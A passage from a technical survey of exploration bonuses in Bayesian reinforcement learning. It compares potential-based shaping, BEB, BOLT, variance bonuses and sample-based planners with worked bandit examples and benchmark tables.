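Lidayan and colleagues tested the first theorem in meta-learning, where an outer algorithm trains a neural network to learn well across many tasks. Each task was a bandit with ten pulls and two arms, one giving a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The potential was the number of times the network had pulled the first arm that gave a reward. Only the outer algorithm received the bonus. Over ten runs, the outer algorithm found good strategies sooner with the bonus than without it, and still converged to the optimal one. When it received the pull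 count itself as a reward, it converged to a strategy that stuck with the first arm to give a reward, even if that arm then kept failing.

However, this bandit does not test exploration. A success on one arm and a failure on the other are equally likely and equally strong evidence, so both arms always give the agent the same amount of information. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore pulls whichever arm looks better. Over the ten pulls, it loses about 0.62 in expected reward compared with always pulling the better arm, while random choice loses 4. The experiment shows that the potential can speed up training without changing its end point.

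The second experiment did require exploration. The agent faced 100 levers, only one of which paid out, giving 10 per pull. It was a DQN with $\gamma = 0.9$ that explored by random choice, and the potential was the number of different levers it had tried. Over 32 runs, the potential-based bonus made the agent try more levers on average, and it still settled on the right one. A bonus for varied behaviour, ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, kept drawing the agent away from the paying lever. Pulling ten different levers in a row earns an entropy bonus of at least 23 per step, more than the 10 from the paying lever.

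Mountain Car is a standard control problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. Each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses over ten runs:

- A reward for distance from the valley floor made the car climb higher early on, but it then learned to avoid the goal. They had multiplied the distance by 4, so any step more than 0.25 from the bottom earned more than it cost, and reaching the goal would have ended this income.
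- With distance as an ordinary potential, the optimal policy was safe but the agent learned no faster. The car paid back the bonus each time it rolled downhill.
- With the greatest distance so far as the potential, smoothed over time, rolling back cost nothing extra. The car reached the goal sooner and went on doing so.

The greatest distance so far never decreases and cannot exceed the width of the valley, so it meets the conditions of the second theorem.

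### Which familiar bonuses qualify

Lidayan and colleagues write that bounded, rising potentials include count-based rewards and information gain, but this is true of only some count-based rewards. For a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt n$, the obvious potential is the sum of the bonuses received so far, which never falls but has no upper bound.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that maximising the undiscounted sum of such bonuses can fail to make an agent explore. In its example, an agent can either inspect a machine to learn whether its alarm will ever ring, or play with a display that shows random digits and colours. Under a pseudo-count bonus, every policy's total over an infinite run is infinite, so the totals cannot rank the policies. Over any fixed horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total skips the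 inspection. Cumulative information gain, by contrast, always gives a higher score to a policy that is strictly more informative in the paper's sense, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and each has positive prior probability.

The second theorem's conclusion can still hold with an unbounded count potential when there are finitely many state-action pairs and all episodes have the same length. The potential can rise by $\epsilon$ within $N$ steps only if the agent visits some pair with a count of at most $(N\beta/\epsilon)^2$, and only finitely many such visits are possible. This argument fails in a video game that keeps producing new screens. A designer can also choose a bounded potential, such as the number of different pairs tried or the sum of $-\beta/\sqrt n$ over all pairs. Both reward novelty differently from MBIE-EB, which has no built-in later deduction to offset its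 bonus.

Information gain is also problematic because its potential, the negative entropy of the belief, grows without limit as a Dirichlet belief narrows. With finitely many possible MDPs, the potential is bounded but can fall, because surprising evidence can move a belief from 90 percent certainty to an even split. Using the highest value so far, as in Mountain Car, would prevent these drops.

The variance bonus $B(s,a,b)$ can be recast in a similar way, by using the agent's total remaining uncertainty with a minus sign as the potential:

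$$\phi(b) = -\sum_{s,a}B(s,a,b)$$

With finitely many pairs and bounded rewards, this potential is bounded, so the first theorem applies. The second theorem does not apply directly, because a variance can rise on some histories and make the potential fall. In the switch example with $\beta = 3$, the potential starts at $-3.62$ and rises to 0 when the agent presses the switch. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of the task, an agent that never presses the switch receives the same 3.62 at the end. Pressing at the last step then has no advantage, and the agent with foresight presses at the first step, as the Bayes-optimal policy does.

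### A planner with a frozen belief ignores the potential

BEB and the variance bonus were made for planners that hold the belief fixed, and a potential-based bonus does not change what such a planner does. Only the physical state changes as it plans, so the bonus for a move is $\gamma\,\phi(s',b)-\phi(s,b)$ with the same $b$ throughout. This is an ordinary potential-based bonus in the mean MDP, so the 1999 theorem applies. If the potential depends only on the belief, every action earns the same bonus, $(\gamma-1)\,\phi(b)$, so adding it will not make an agent try a risky arm that it would otherwise never try.

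A designer could get round this by computing the expected bonus for each pair with one real update of the belief, and then freezing the results in a table. With $V^*$ as the potential, the internal reward becomes

$$R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a,b)\,V^*(s',b')-V^*(s,b)$$

which is zero for a Bayes-optimal action and negative for any other, so the planner chooses correctly. With any cruder potential the guarantee is lost, because the frozen entries no longer cancel along the plan.

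In the bandit with a safe arm that pays 0.55, suppose the potential is minus the standard deviation of the belief about the risky arm. The first pull of the risky arm lowers this standard deviation from 0.289 to 0.236, which gives a bonus of 0.053. This just exceeds the risky arm's initial deficit of 0.05, so the agent tries that arm. But the bonus shrinks as $n^{-3/2}$, even faster than BEB's, so by Kolter and Ng's second theorem the agent can abandon the better arm for good.

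### How a harmless bonus can still guide a limited agent

Learning algorithms such as DQN respond to potentials because they learn from the bonuses they receive. In the lever experiment, pulling a new lever gave a bonus 0.9 higher than pulling an old one. It also raised the potential by 1, which lowered every later bonus by 0.1, and the discounted sum of those reductions is exactly 0.9. But the agent's state did not include the number of levers it had tried, so it linked the extra 0.9 to the new lever but not the later reductions, which affected all levers alike. An agent that kept track of the whole history would have found that trying a new lever brought no net bonus.

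Wiewiora (2011) proves that, for potentials over physical states, a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates are higher by the potential. The bonus thus acts as a first guess, which experience gradually overrides. Bahrpeyma stresses that a guarantee about the optimal policy does not determine whether learning becomes faster or slower.

Planners that search only part of the tree of possible futures can benefit too. *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2015) used potentials over pairs of state and belief nine years before *BAMDP Shaping*, but did not prove the general theorem. Its planner keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each future situation and expands the tree where the gap matters most. The paper proves that a potential that shifts both bounds equally does not change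 the search. The planner therefore shifts the upper bounds by a constant, which draws the search towards futures with a high potential. For any given tree, the agent still takes the same action as it would without the bonus.

One of their potentials was the value function that BEB computes. An exploration bonus thus served as a hint about where to search, and no longer changed the goal. With 0.1 seconds of computation per step, the total task rewards were:

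| Problem | Flat prior, BEB potential | Flat prior, no potential | Sparse prior, BEB potential | Sparse prior, no potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state chain | 2,556 | 2,516 | 2,924 | 2,962 |
| Double loop | 300 | 297 | 249 | 247 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 71.9 | 69.8 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 28.2 | 21.4 | 36.3 | 33.9 |
| Maze with 264 states | 937 | 772 | 967 | 952 |

The differences on the chain and the double loop are within the margin of error. The potential helped most in the two largest problems with the flat prior, where the search could cover the smallest share of the relevant possibilities. There was much less room for improvement with a sparse prior, which favours few possible next states. Kim and colleagues chose the best of six values of $\beta$ for each problem, so the table somewhat overstates how well the BEB potential performs.

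### Repaying the bonus at the end of an episode

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, use another method to convert almost any bonus into one that keeps the MDP's optimal policy optimal, provided the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when the algorithm deducts the whole sum, adjusted for discounting. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the agent's limits, because the deduction comes so late that the agent has trouble learning that the bonus will be cancelled.

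The test environment was a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and the bonus was inversely proportional to the visit count. At the larger of the two discount factors tested, the agent never learned the task without a bonus. With the largest ordinary bonus, it needed about 6.1 million steps to learn the task and then took 62 moves per episode. The converted bonus reduced these figures to 1.3 million steps and 51 moves. It worked only when the average bonus was also subtracted at every step, because otherwise the deduction at the end of the episode became too large. In a 640-step episode with $\gamma = 0.995$, a bonus of 1 at the first step leads to a deduction of about 25.

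Lidayan and colleagues object that this method is unsuitable for rewarding information, because information keeps its value after an episode ends. The method also has trouble with long episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, along with a generalisation from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that can deduct each bonus after a fixed delay, and a third method that shrinks the bonus to zero during training. None of the three did better than the plain RND bonus.

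Their own method, ADOPS, did. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best, and then only by enough to prevent that. They prove that some of the resulting bonuses cannot be written in the potential form used by the earlier methods. This is compatible with the necessity theorems, which concern bonuses that are safe in every environment, because ADOPS adjusts the bonus to the particular environment. The ideal version needs the optimal values for the task, which the agent does not have, so in practice ADOPS uses a neural network's estimates of them. ADOPS preserves the optimal policy for the true MDP, not the Bayes-optimal policy.

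## How far the bonuses lie from the Bayes-optimal policy

The table compares the main methods. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The coefficients are for the five-state chain with $\gamma = 0.95$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The last column gives the best values that Kawaguchi and Araya-López found when they tuned all five methods on that problem.

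| Method | Standard of comparison | Priors the proof covers | Bad steps, without logarithms | Coefficient in theory | Coefficient as tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBIE-EB | Optimal policy for the true MDP | Needs no prior | S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶) | about 76 | 2.5 |
| Variance bonus | Optimal policy for the true MDP, drawn from the prior | Any in which experience with one pair never makes another harder to learn | Σ C(s,a) / (ε(1−γ)²) | about 6,000 | 4.9 |
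| BEB | Bayes-optimal policy | Independent Dirichlet, known rewards | SAH⁴ / (ε²(1−γ)²) | 45,000 | 2.5 |
| BOLT | Bayes-optimal policy | Independent Dirichlet, known rewards | SAH² / (ε²(1−γ)²) | 150 | 1.4 |
| POT | Bayesian planner that ignores unlikely futures | Independent Dirichlet, known rewards | SAθ² / (ε²(1−γ)²) | about 13,200 | 3.2 |

C(s,a) is the number of visits after which a state-action pair counts as known, and θ is the number of imagined observations in POT, which varies. The coefficients multiply different quantities, so they can only be compared within a row. BEB's theoretical coefficient is 18,000 times its best one, and BOLT's is about 100 times its best one.

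After tuning, the choice of method affected total reward less than chance did. The best and worst methods differed by 21 points in average total reward over 1,000 steps. Among the BEB runs alone, a tenth had totals below 302 and another tenth had totals above 383.

### The two-arm example under each bonus

Take again the bandit with a safe arm that pays 0.55, and suppose the risky arm fails every time. After $n$ failures the agent's uniform belief has become Beta$(1,n+1)$, with mean and standard deviation

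$$\frac{1}{n+2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n+2}\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n+3}}$$

The safe arm earns no bonus, because the agent knows what it pays. There is only one state, so a planner with a frozen belief pulls the risky arm as long as its mean plus its bonus exceeds 0.55. For BEB and the variance bonus, the conditions are

$$\frac{1}{n+2}+\frac{\beta}{n+3} > 0.55 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n+2}\left(1+\beta_R\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n+3}}\right) > 0.55$$

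BOLT adds $\eta$ imagined successes, so its condition is $(1+\eta)/(n+2+\eta) > 0.55$. The table shows how many consecutive failures it takes for each agent to give up when the coefficients are set to their theoretical values. The Bayes-optimal agent always plans for the next two pulls in the first column, and over an infinite horizon with a discount factor of 0.95 in the second.

| Agent | Two pulls ahead | Discount factor 0.95 |
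|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1 | 2 |
| BOLT | 2 (η = 2) | 123 (η = 150) |
| BEB | 14 (β = 8) | about 82,000 (β = 45,000) |
| Variance bonus | 22 (β_R = 12.65) | 22 (β_R = 12.65) |
| MBIE-EB | – | about 17,000 (β = 72) |

With $\beta = 2H^2 = 8$, BEB values the risky arm at 0.567 after 13 failures and at 0.533 after 14. The variance bonus, whose coefficient is $1/\sqrt\rho = \sqrt{160} \approx 12.65$ for $\rho = 0.05/8$, values it at 0.570 after 21 failures and at 0.547 after 22. The count for the variance bonus assumes that the agent replans after every pull, whereas the agent in the theorem of Sorg and colleagues replans only when a state-action pair becomes known.

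The variance bonus has the same count in both columns because its coefficient for uncertain rewards does not depend on the horizon. If the designer instead described the payoffs as transitions between two states, the coefficient would be multiplied by $\gamma|S|/(1-\gamma)$, which is 38 here.

The extra pulls reduce the average reward. In a task that lasts only two pulls, the Bayes-optimal policy earns 1.108 on average, and an agent that never explores, which has no guarantee, earns 1.10. BOLT, BEB and the variance bonus at their theoretical coefficients all pull the risky arm twice regardless of the first outcome, and earn 1.00. This does not contradict the theorems, which allow far more than two bad steps.

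Much of the excess comes from loose proofs. For BEB, the tighter calculation replaces $2H^2$ with $H^2/4$, which gives $\beta = 1$, and the agent stops after 2 failures instead of 14. For the variance bonus, Chebyshev's inequality accounts for most of the delay. The exact probability that the risky arm is better than the safe one after $n$ failures is $0.45^{n+1}$. An agent that gave up once this probability fell below the same $\rho$ would stop after 6 failures instead of 22.

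The rest of the delay arises because the agents give up on the risky arm at different probabilities that it is better. The Bayes-optimal agent with two pulls ahead gives up when that probability is still 20 percent, while the variance-bonus agent continues until it is about one in 95 million.

Both bonuses can match the Bayes-optimal agent with a well-chosen coefficient. BEB begins to explore when its coefficient is just above 0.15, and the variance bonus when its coefficient is just above 0.17. At these values, both agents stop after one failure and earn the full 1.108 in the two-pull task. But BEB stops after one failure only if $\beta$ is below about 0.87, and after two only if $\beta$ is between 0.87 and 1.5, so no single coefficient suits both the two-pull task and the discounted one.

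### What the bonuses leave out

The first cause of the gap is that a bonus can reward information that could not change any decision. Suppose the agent has two pulls left and the risky arm has just failed once, so its estimate for that arm is 1/3. A success would raise the estimate only to 1/2, and the agent would still choose the safe arm for the last pull. Trying the risky arm again therefore has no value beyond its immediate reward, but BEB with $\beta = 8$ still adds a bonus of 2, nearly four times the safe arm's payment. The Wumpus agent that kept mapping pits made the same mistake on a larger scale.

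Uncertainty about several steps adds to this excess, because per-step bonuses sum standard deviations that would partly cancel.

The second cause is that BEB's bonus reflects the horizon only through a constant, and the count in its denominator does not indicate how many steps remain. Like a bonus based on value variance, BEB therefore explores even with one pull left. It chooses the risky arm for every $\beta$ above 0.15 and loses 0.05 on average. Recomputing the theoretical coefficient for the shorter horizon does not solve this, because at $H = 1$ the coefficient is 2 and the bonus for an untried risky arm is 0.67. Kolter and Ng themselves point out that a Bayesian agent gains nothing from exploration that cannot help within its horizon.

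In a discounted task, the horizon does not shrink as the agent acts, but the discount factor still determines how long information stays useful. Changing the factor from 0.95 to 0.99 will therefore probably require retuning the bonus.

The third cause is irreversible harm. Suppose an agent earns 0.55 per step, which is worth 11 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. It can pull a lever once, which is equally likely to raise its income to 1 per step or to end it, immediately and permanently in either case. Pulling is worth $0.5 \times 20 = 10$, so the Bayes-optimal agent does not pull the lever, and neither does a planner that uses the mean MDP without a bonus. If the prior counts as two imagined observations, BEB adds $\beta/3$ to the value of pulling, so a BEB agent pulls the lever for any $\beta$ above 3.

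A better constant would not help an agent that must be optimistic about the true MDP. If the lever is good, the best policy in the true MDP is worth 20, so the agent must value its position at 20 or more. It knows the exact reward for its ordinary work, so the missing value can only come from a bonus of at least 10 on the lever, which forces it to take the gamble. Optimism about the Bayes-optimal value does not force the gamble, because that value is 11 and an agent with no bonus already computes it correctly.

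As in the Wumpus cave, neither standard counts the losses that follow such a mistake, because both compare policies from the agent's current state.

### A comparison with exact Bayes-optimal choices

For bandits, the Gittins index gives the Bayes-optimal choice exactly. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* used the index to test its sampling planner, BAMCP. In each simulation, BAMCP draws one MDP from the belief and uses it to simulate a path through a tree of future actions and observations. It then averages the results across simulations.

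In the test, an agent chooses between a sure arm that pays 0.5 and an unknown arm with the belief Beta$(a,b)$, at a discount factor of 0.95. For the beliefs tested, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the unknown arm if $b \le a+1$, and also if $b = a+2$ and $a \ge 6$. An agent without a bonus follows the estimated mean and rejects the unknown arm whenever $b > a$.

The experiment did not include an exploration bonus, but its rule makes it easy to check one. If $b = a+k$, BEB pulls the unknown arm when

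$$\beta > \frac{k\,(2a+k+1)}{2\,(2a+k)}$$

For $k = 1$ the right-hand side is at most 0.67, and for $k = 3$ it is always above 1.5. For $k = 2$ it is 1.083 at $a = 5$ and 1.071 at $a = 6$. BEB with $\beta = 1.08$ therefore makes the Bayes-optimal choice for every belief in that range. Any $\beta$ between 0.67 and 1.5 can make mistakes only when $b = a+2$, where the two choices are often close in value.

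No coefficient makes the variance bonus match the Bayes-optimal policy. The coefficient would have to be above 0.71 to pull the arm at Beta(1,2) but below 0.61 to reject it at Beta(5,7). The standard deviation shrinks too slowly as evidence accumulates, so a coefficient large enough at the start is too large later. BOLT pulls the unknown arm whenever $\eta$ exceeds $k$. With $\eta$ between 1 and 2, it differs from the Bayes-optimal policy only when $b = a+2$ and $a$ is at least 6.

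This is good evidence that a bonus of order $1/n$ has roughly the right shape for a discounted bandit. It does not support the theoretical coefficient, because with $\beta = 45{,}000$, BEB would keep pulling the unknown arm until failures outnumbered successes by about 90,000. A bandit also does not test how well a bonus works when the agent has to travel to reach the parts of the environment it does not know.

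### Benchmarks on larger problems

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* also ran BEB beside BAMCP on four problems with several states. The double loop consists of two circular routes, one of which pays more. In the two grids, the only reward is in the corner opposite the start, and in the maze the agent collects flags. The experimenters tried values of $\beta$ from 0.5 to 20 and kept the best one for each problem. They left BAMCP's own exploration constant unchanged. The table gives total rewards without discounting, with planning limited to between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds per step:

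| Problem | States | Steps | BAMCP | BEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop | 9 | 1,000 | 387.6 | 386.0 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 25 | 1,000 | 72.9 | 67.5 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 2,000 | 32.7 | 10.0 |
| Maze | 264 | 20,000 | 965.2 | 184.6 |

BEB earned over 99 percent of BAMCP's reward on the double loop, but only 31 percent on the larger grid and 19 percent in the maze. The last two differences are far larger than the margins of error. The larger grid has 400 state-action pairs, so 2,000 steps allow an average of only five visits to each, and an agent that tries to explore them all has little time left to collect rewards.

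The prior probably contributed too. For the grids and the maze, the agents used a sparse prior, under which each action is likely to have few possible outcomes. BAMCP can use this when it simulates future learning. BEB uses the prior to estimate transitions, but its bonus depends only on a count.

Each of these problems is a single fixed MDP. Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, object that experimenters who know the hidden transition probabilities may tune their methods to those probabilities. They therefore drew many MDPs at random for each test and averaged the discounted reward. Their problems were a chain with five states and three actions, a double loop with nine states and two actions, and a 5 × 5 grid with four actions.

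Each agent started with one of two priors. The accurate prior was the distribution from which the experimenters drew the MDPs, and it ruled out impossible transitions. The uniform prior gave every next state a count of one. The table shows the best score for each method over all its tested parameters:

| Method | Chain, accurate prior | Double loop, accurate prior | Grid, accurate prior | Chain, uniform prior | Grid, uniform prior |
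|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPS-DS | 42.5 | 3.10 | 7.03 | 39.3 | 1.09 |
| BEB | 41.7 | 3.09 | 6.76 | 38.3 | 0.29 |
| ε-greedy | 40.6 | 3.05 | 6.90 | 37.7 | 0.63 |
| BAMCP | 35.6 | 3.11 | 6.43 | 33.9 | 0.51 |
| Random actions | 31.1 | 2.79 | 0.22 | 31.7 | 0.23 |

Before the task starts, OPPS-DS simulates MDPs drawn from the prior, tries up to several thousand simple formulas for choosing actions, and keeps the one that collects the most reward. With the accurate prior, BEB's performance did not differ significantly from that of OPPS-DS on any of the three problems. With the uniform prior, BEB remained among the best algorithms on the chain but was hardly better than choosing actions at random on the grid.

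These results are weaker evidence about the bonus than BEB's ranking suggests. On the chain and the grid with the accurate prior, the best ε-greedy agent had $\epsilon = 0$, so it planned in its average model with no bonus and no random actions. Its scores were within the margin of error of BEB's. Deliberate exploration apparently adds little on these problems when an accurate prior already excludes most outcomes.

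The BEB in this benchmark also differs from Kolter and Ng's. Castronovo and colleagues divide $\beta$ by the count of the particular transition, not by one plus the total count for the pair. If the counts include the prior's imagined observations, averaging over the possible next states gives

$$\sum_{s'} \frac{\alpha(s,a,s')}{\alpha_0(s,a)} \cdot \frac{\beta}{\alpha(s,a,s')} = \frac{K\beta}{\alpha_0(s,a)}$$

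where $K$ is the number of next states that the prior allows. The bonus still shrinks as $1/n$, but it is $K$ times as large. Under the uniform prior on the grid, $K$ is about 25, so even the smallest coefficient in the test, 0.25, acts like one of about 6. That coefficient gave the best result on the grid, while the largest, 16, was best on the chain. Since both lie at the ends of the range, better values may exist beyond it.

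With the accurate prior, the score measures the average discounted reward over MDPs drawn from the prior, which is what the Bayes-optimal policy maximises. That policy must therefore do at least as well as the best method in the table, apart from sampling error. Castronovo and colleagues did not compute its value, so how much better it would do is unknown. If approximate methods have nearly equal scores, they may all be close to the optimum or all miss the same reward.

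### The case for a cheap approximation

An advantage of BEB is that it needs little computation. Planning 150 steps ahead on the five-state chain takes about 7,500 multiplications with value iteration. *Learning is planning* gives a formula for the computation needed by BFS3, a planner that searches the tree of future beliefs. With two actions, a depth of 15 and five samples per action, BFS3 needs about 49 million samples for a single decision in the worst case. Far fewer are often enough in practice, but then the guarantee that BFS3 approaches Bayes-optimal behaviour depends on the problem being easy.

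The benchmark by Castronovo and colleagues supports this defence on small problems. They set no time limit but recorded how long each agent took, then compared the methods under different limits. With the accurate prior, BEB matched OPPS-DS on all three problems at a medium amount of computation per decision. At roughly 100 times that amount, BFS3 caught up on the chain and BAMCP on the double loop, but neither caught up on the grid. On the chain, BAMCP even scored below the agent without a bonus, although only BAMCP was approximating the right objective, so solving a simplified problem exactly can work better than solving the full problem roughly.

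For a robot or a website that must act many times a second, losing a few percent of the reward may be acceptable if the plan is ready in time. The loss is harder to justify when mistakes are serious. In a medical trial, for instance, an hour of computation matters little compared with an unnecessary treatment, so a designer would have good reason to search more deeply.

The comparison of computing times also leaves out the time spent on tuning. BEB's scores come from the best of ten coefficients, which the experimenters chose after seeing the results. A designer with an accurate prior could choose the coefficient fairly before the task begins, by simulating MDPs drawn from the prior, as OPPS-DS does. This tuning would happen only once, and each later decision would still take little computing time. If the prior were wrong, however, the simulations could select a coefficient that does badly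 in the real environment.

BEB's speed advantage also depends on a small number of physical states. Value iteration has to cover all of them, while a tree search covers only those reachable from the current one. BAMCP could therefore plan on an infinite grid where the chance of a reward in each cell depends on its row and column. BEB cannot be applied there directly, because its planner would have to solve an MDP with infinitely many states.
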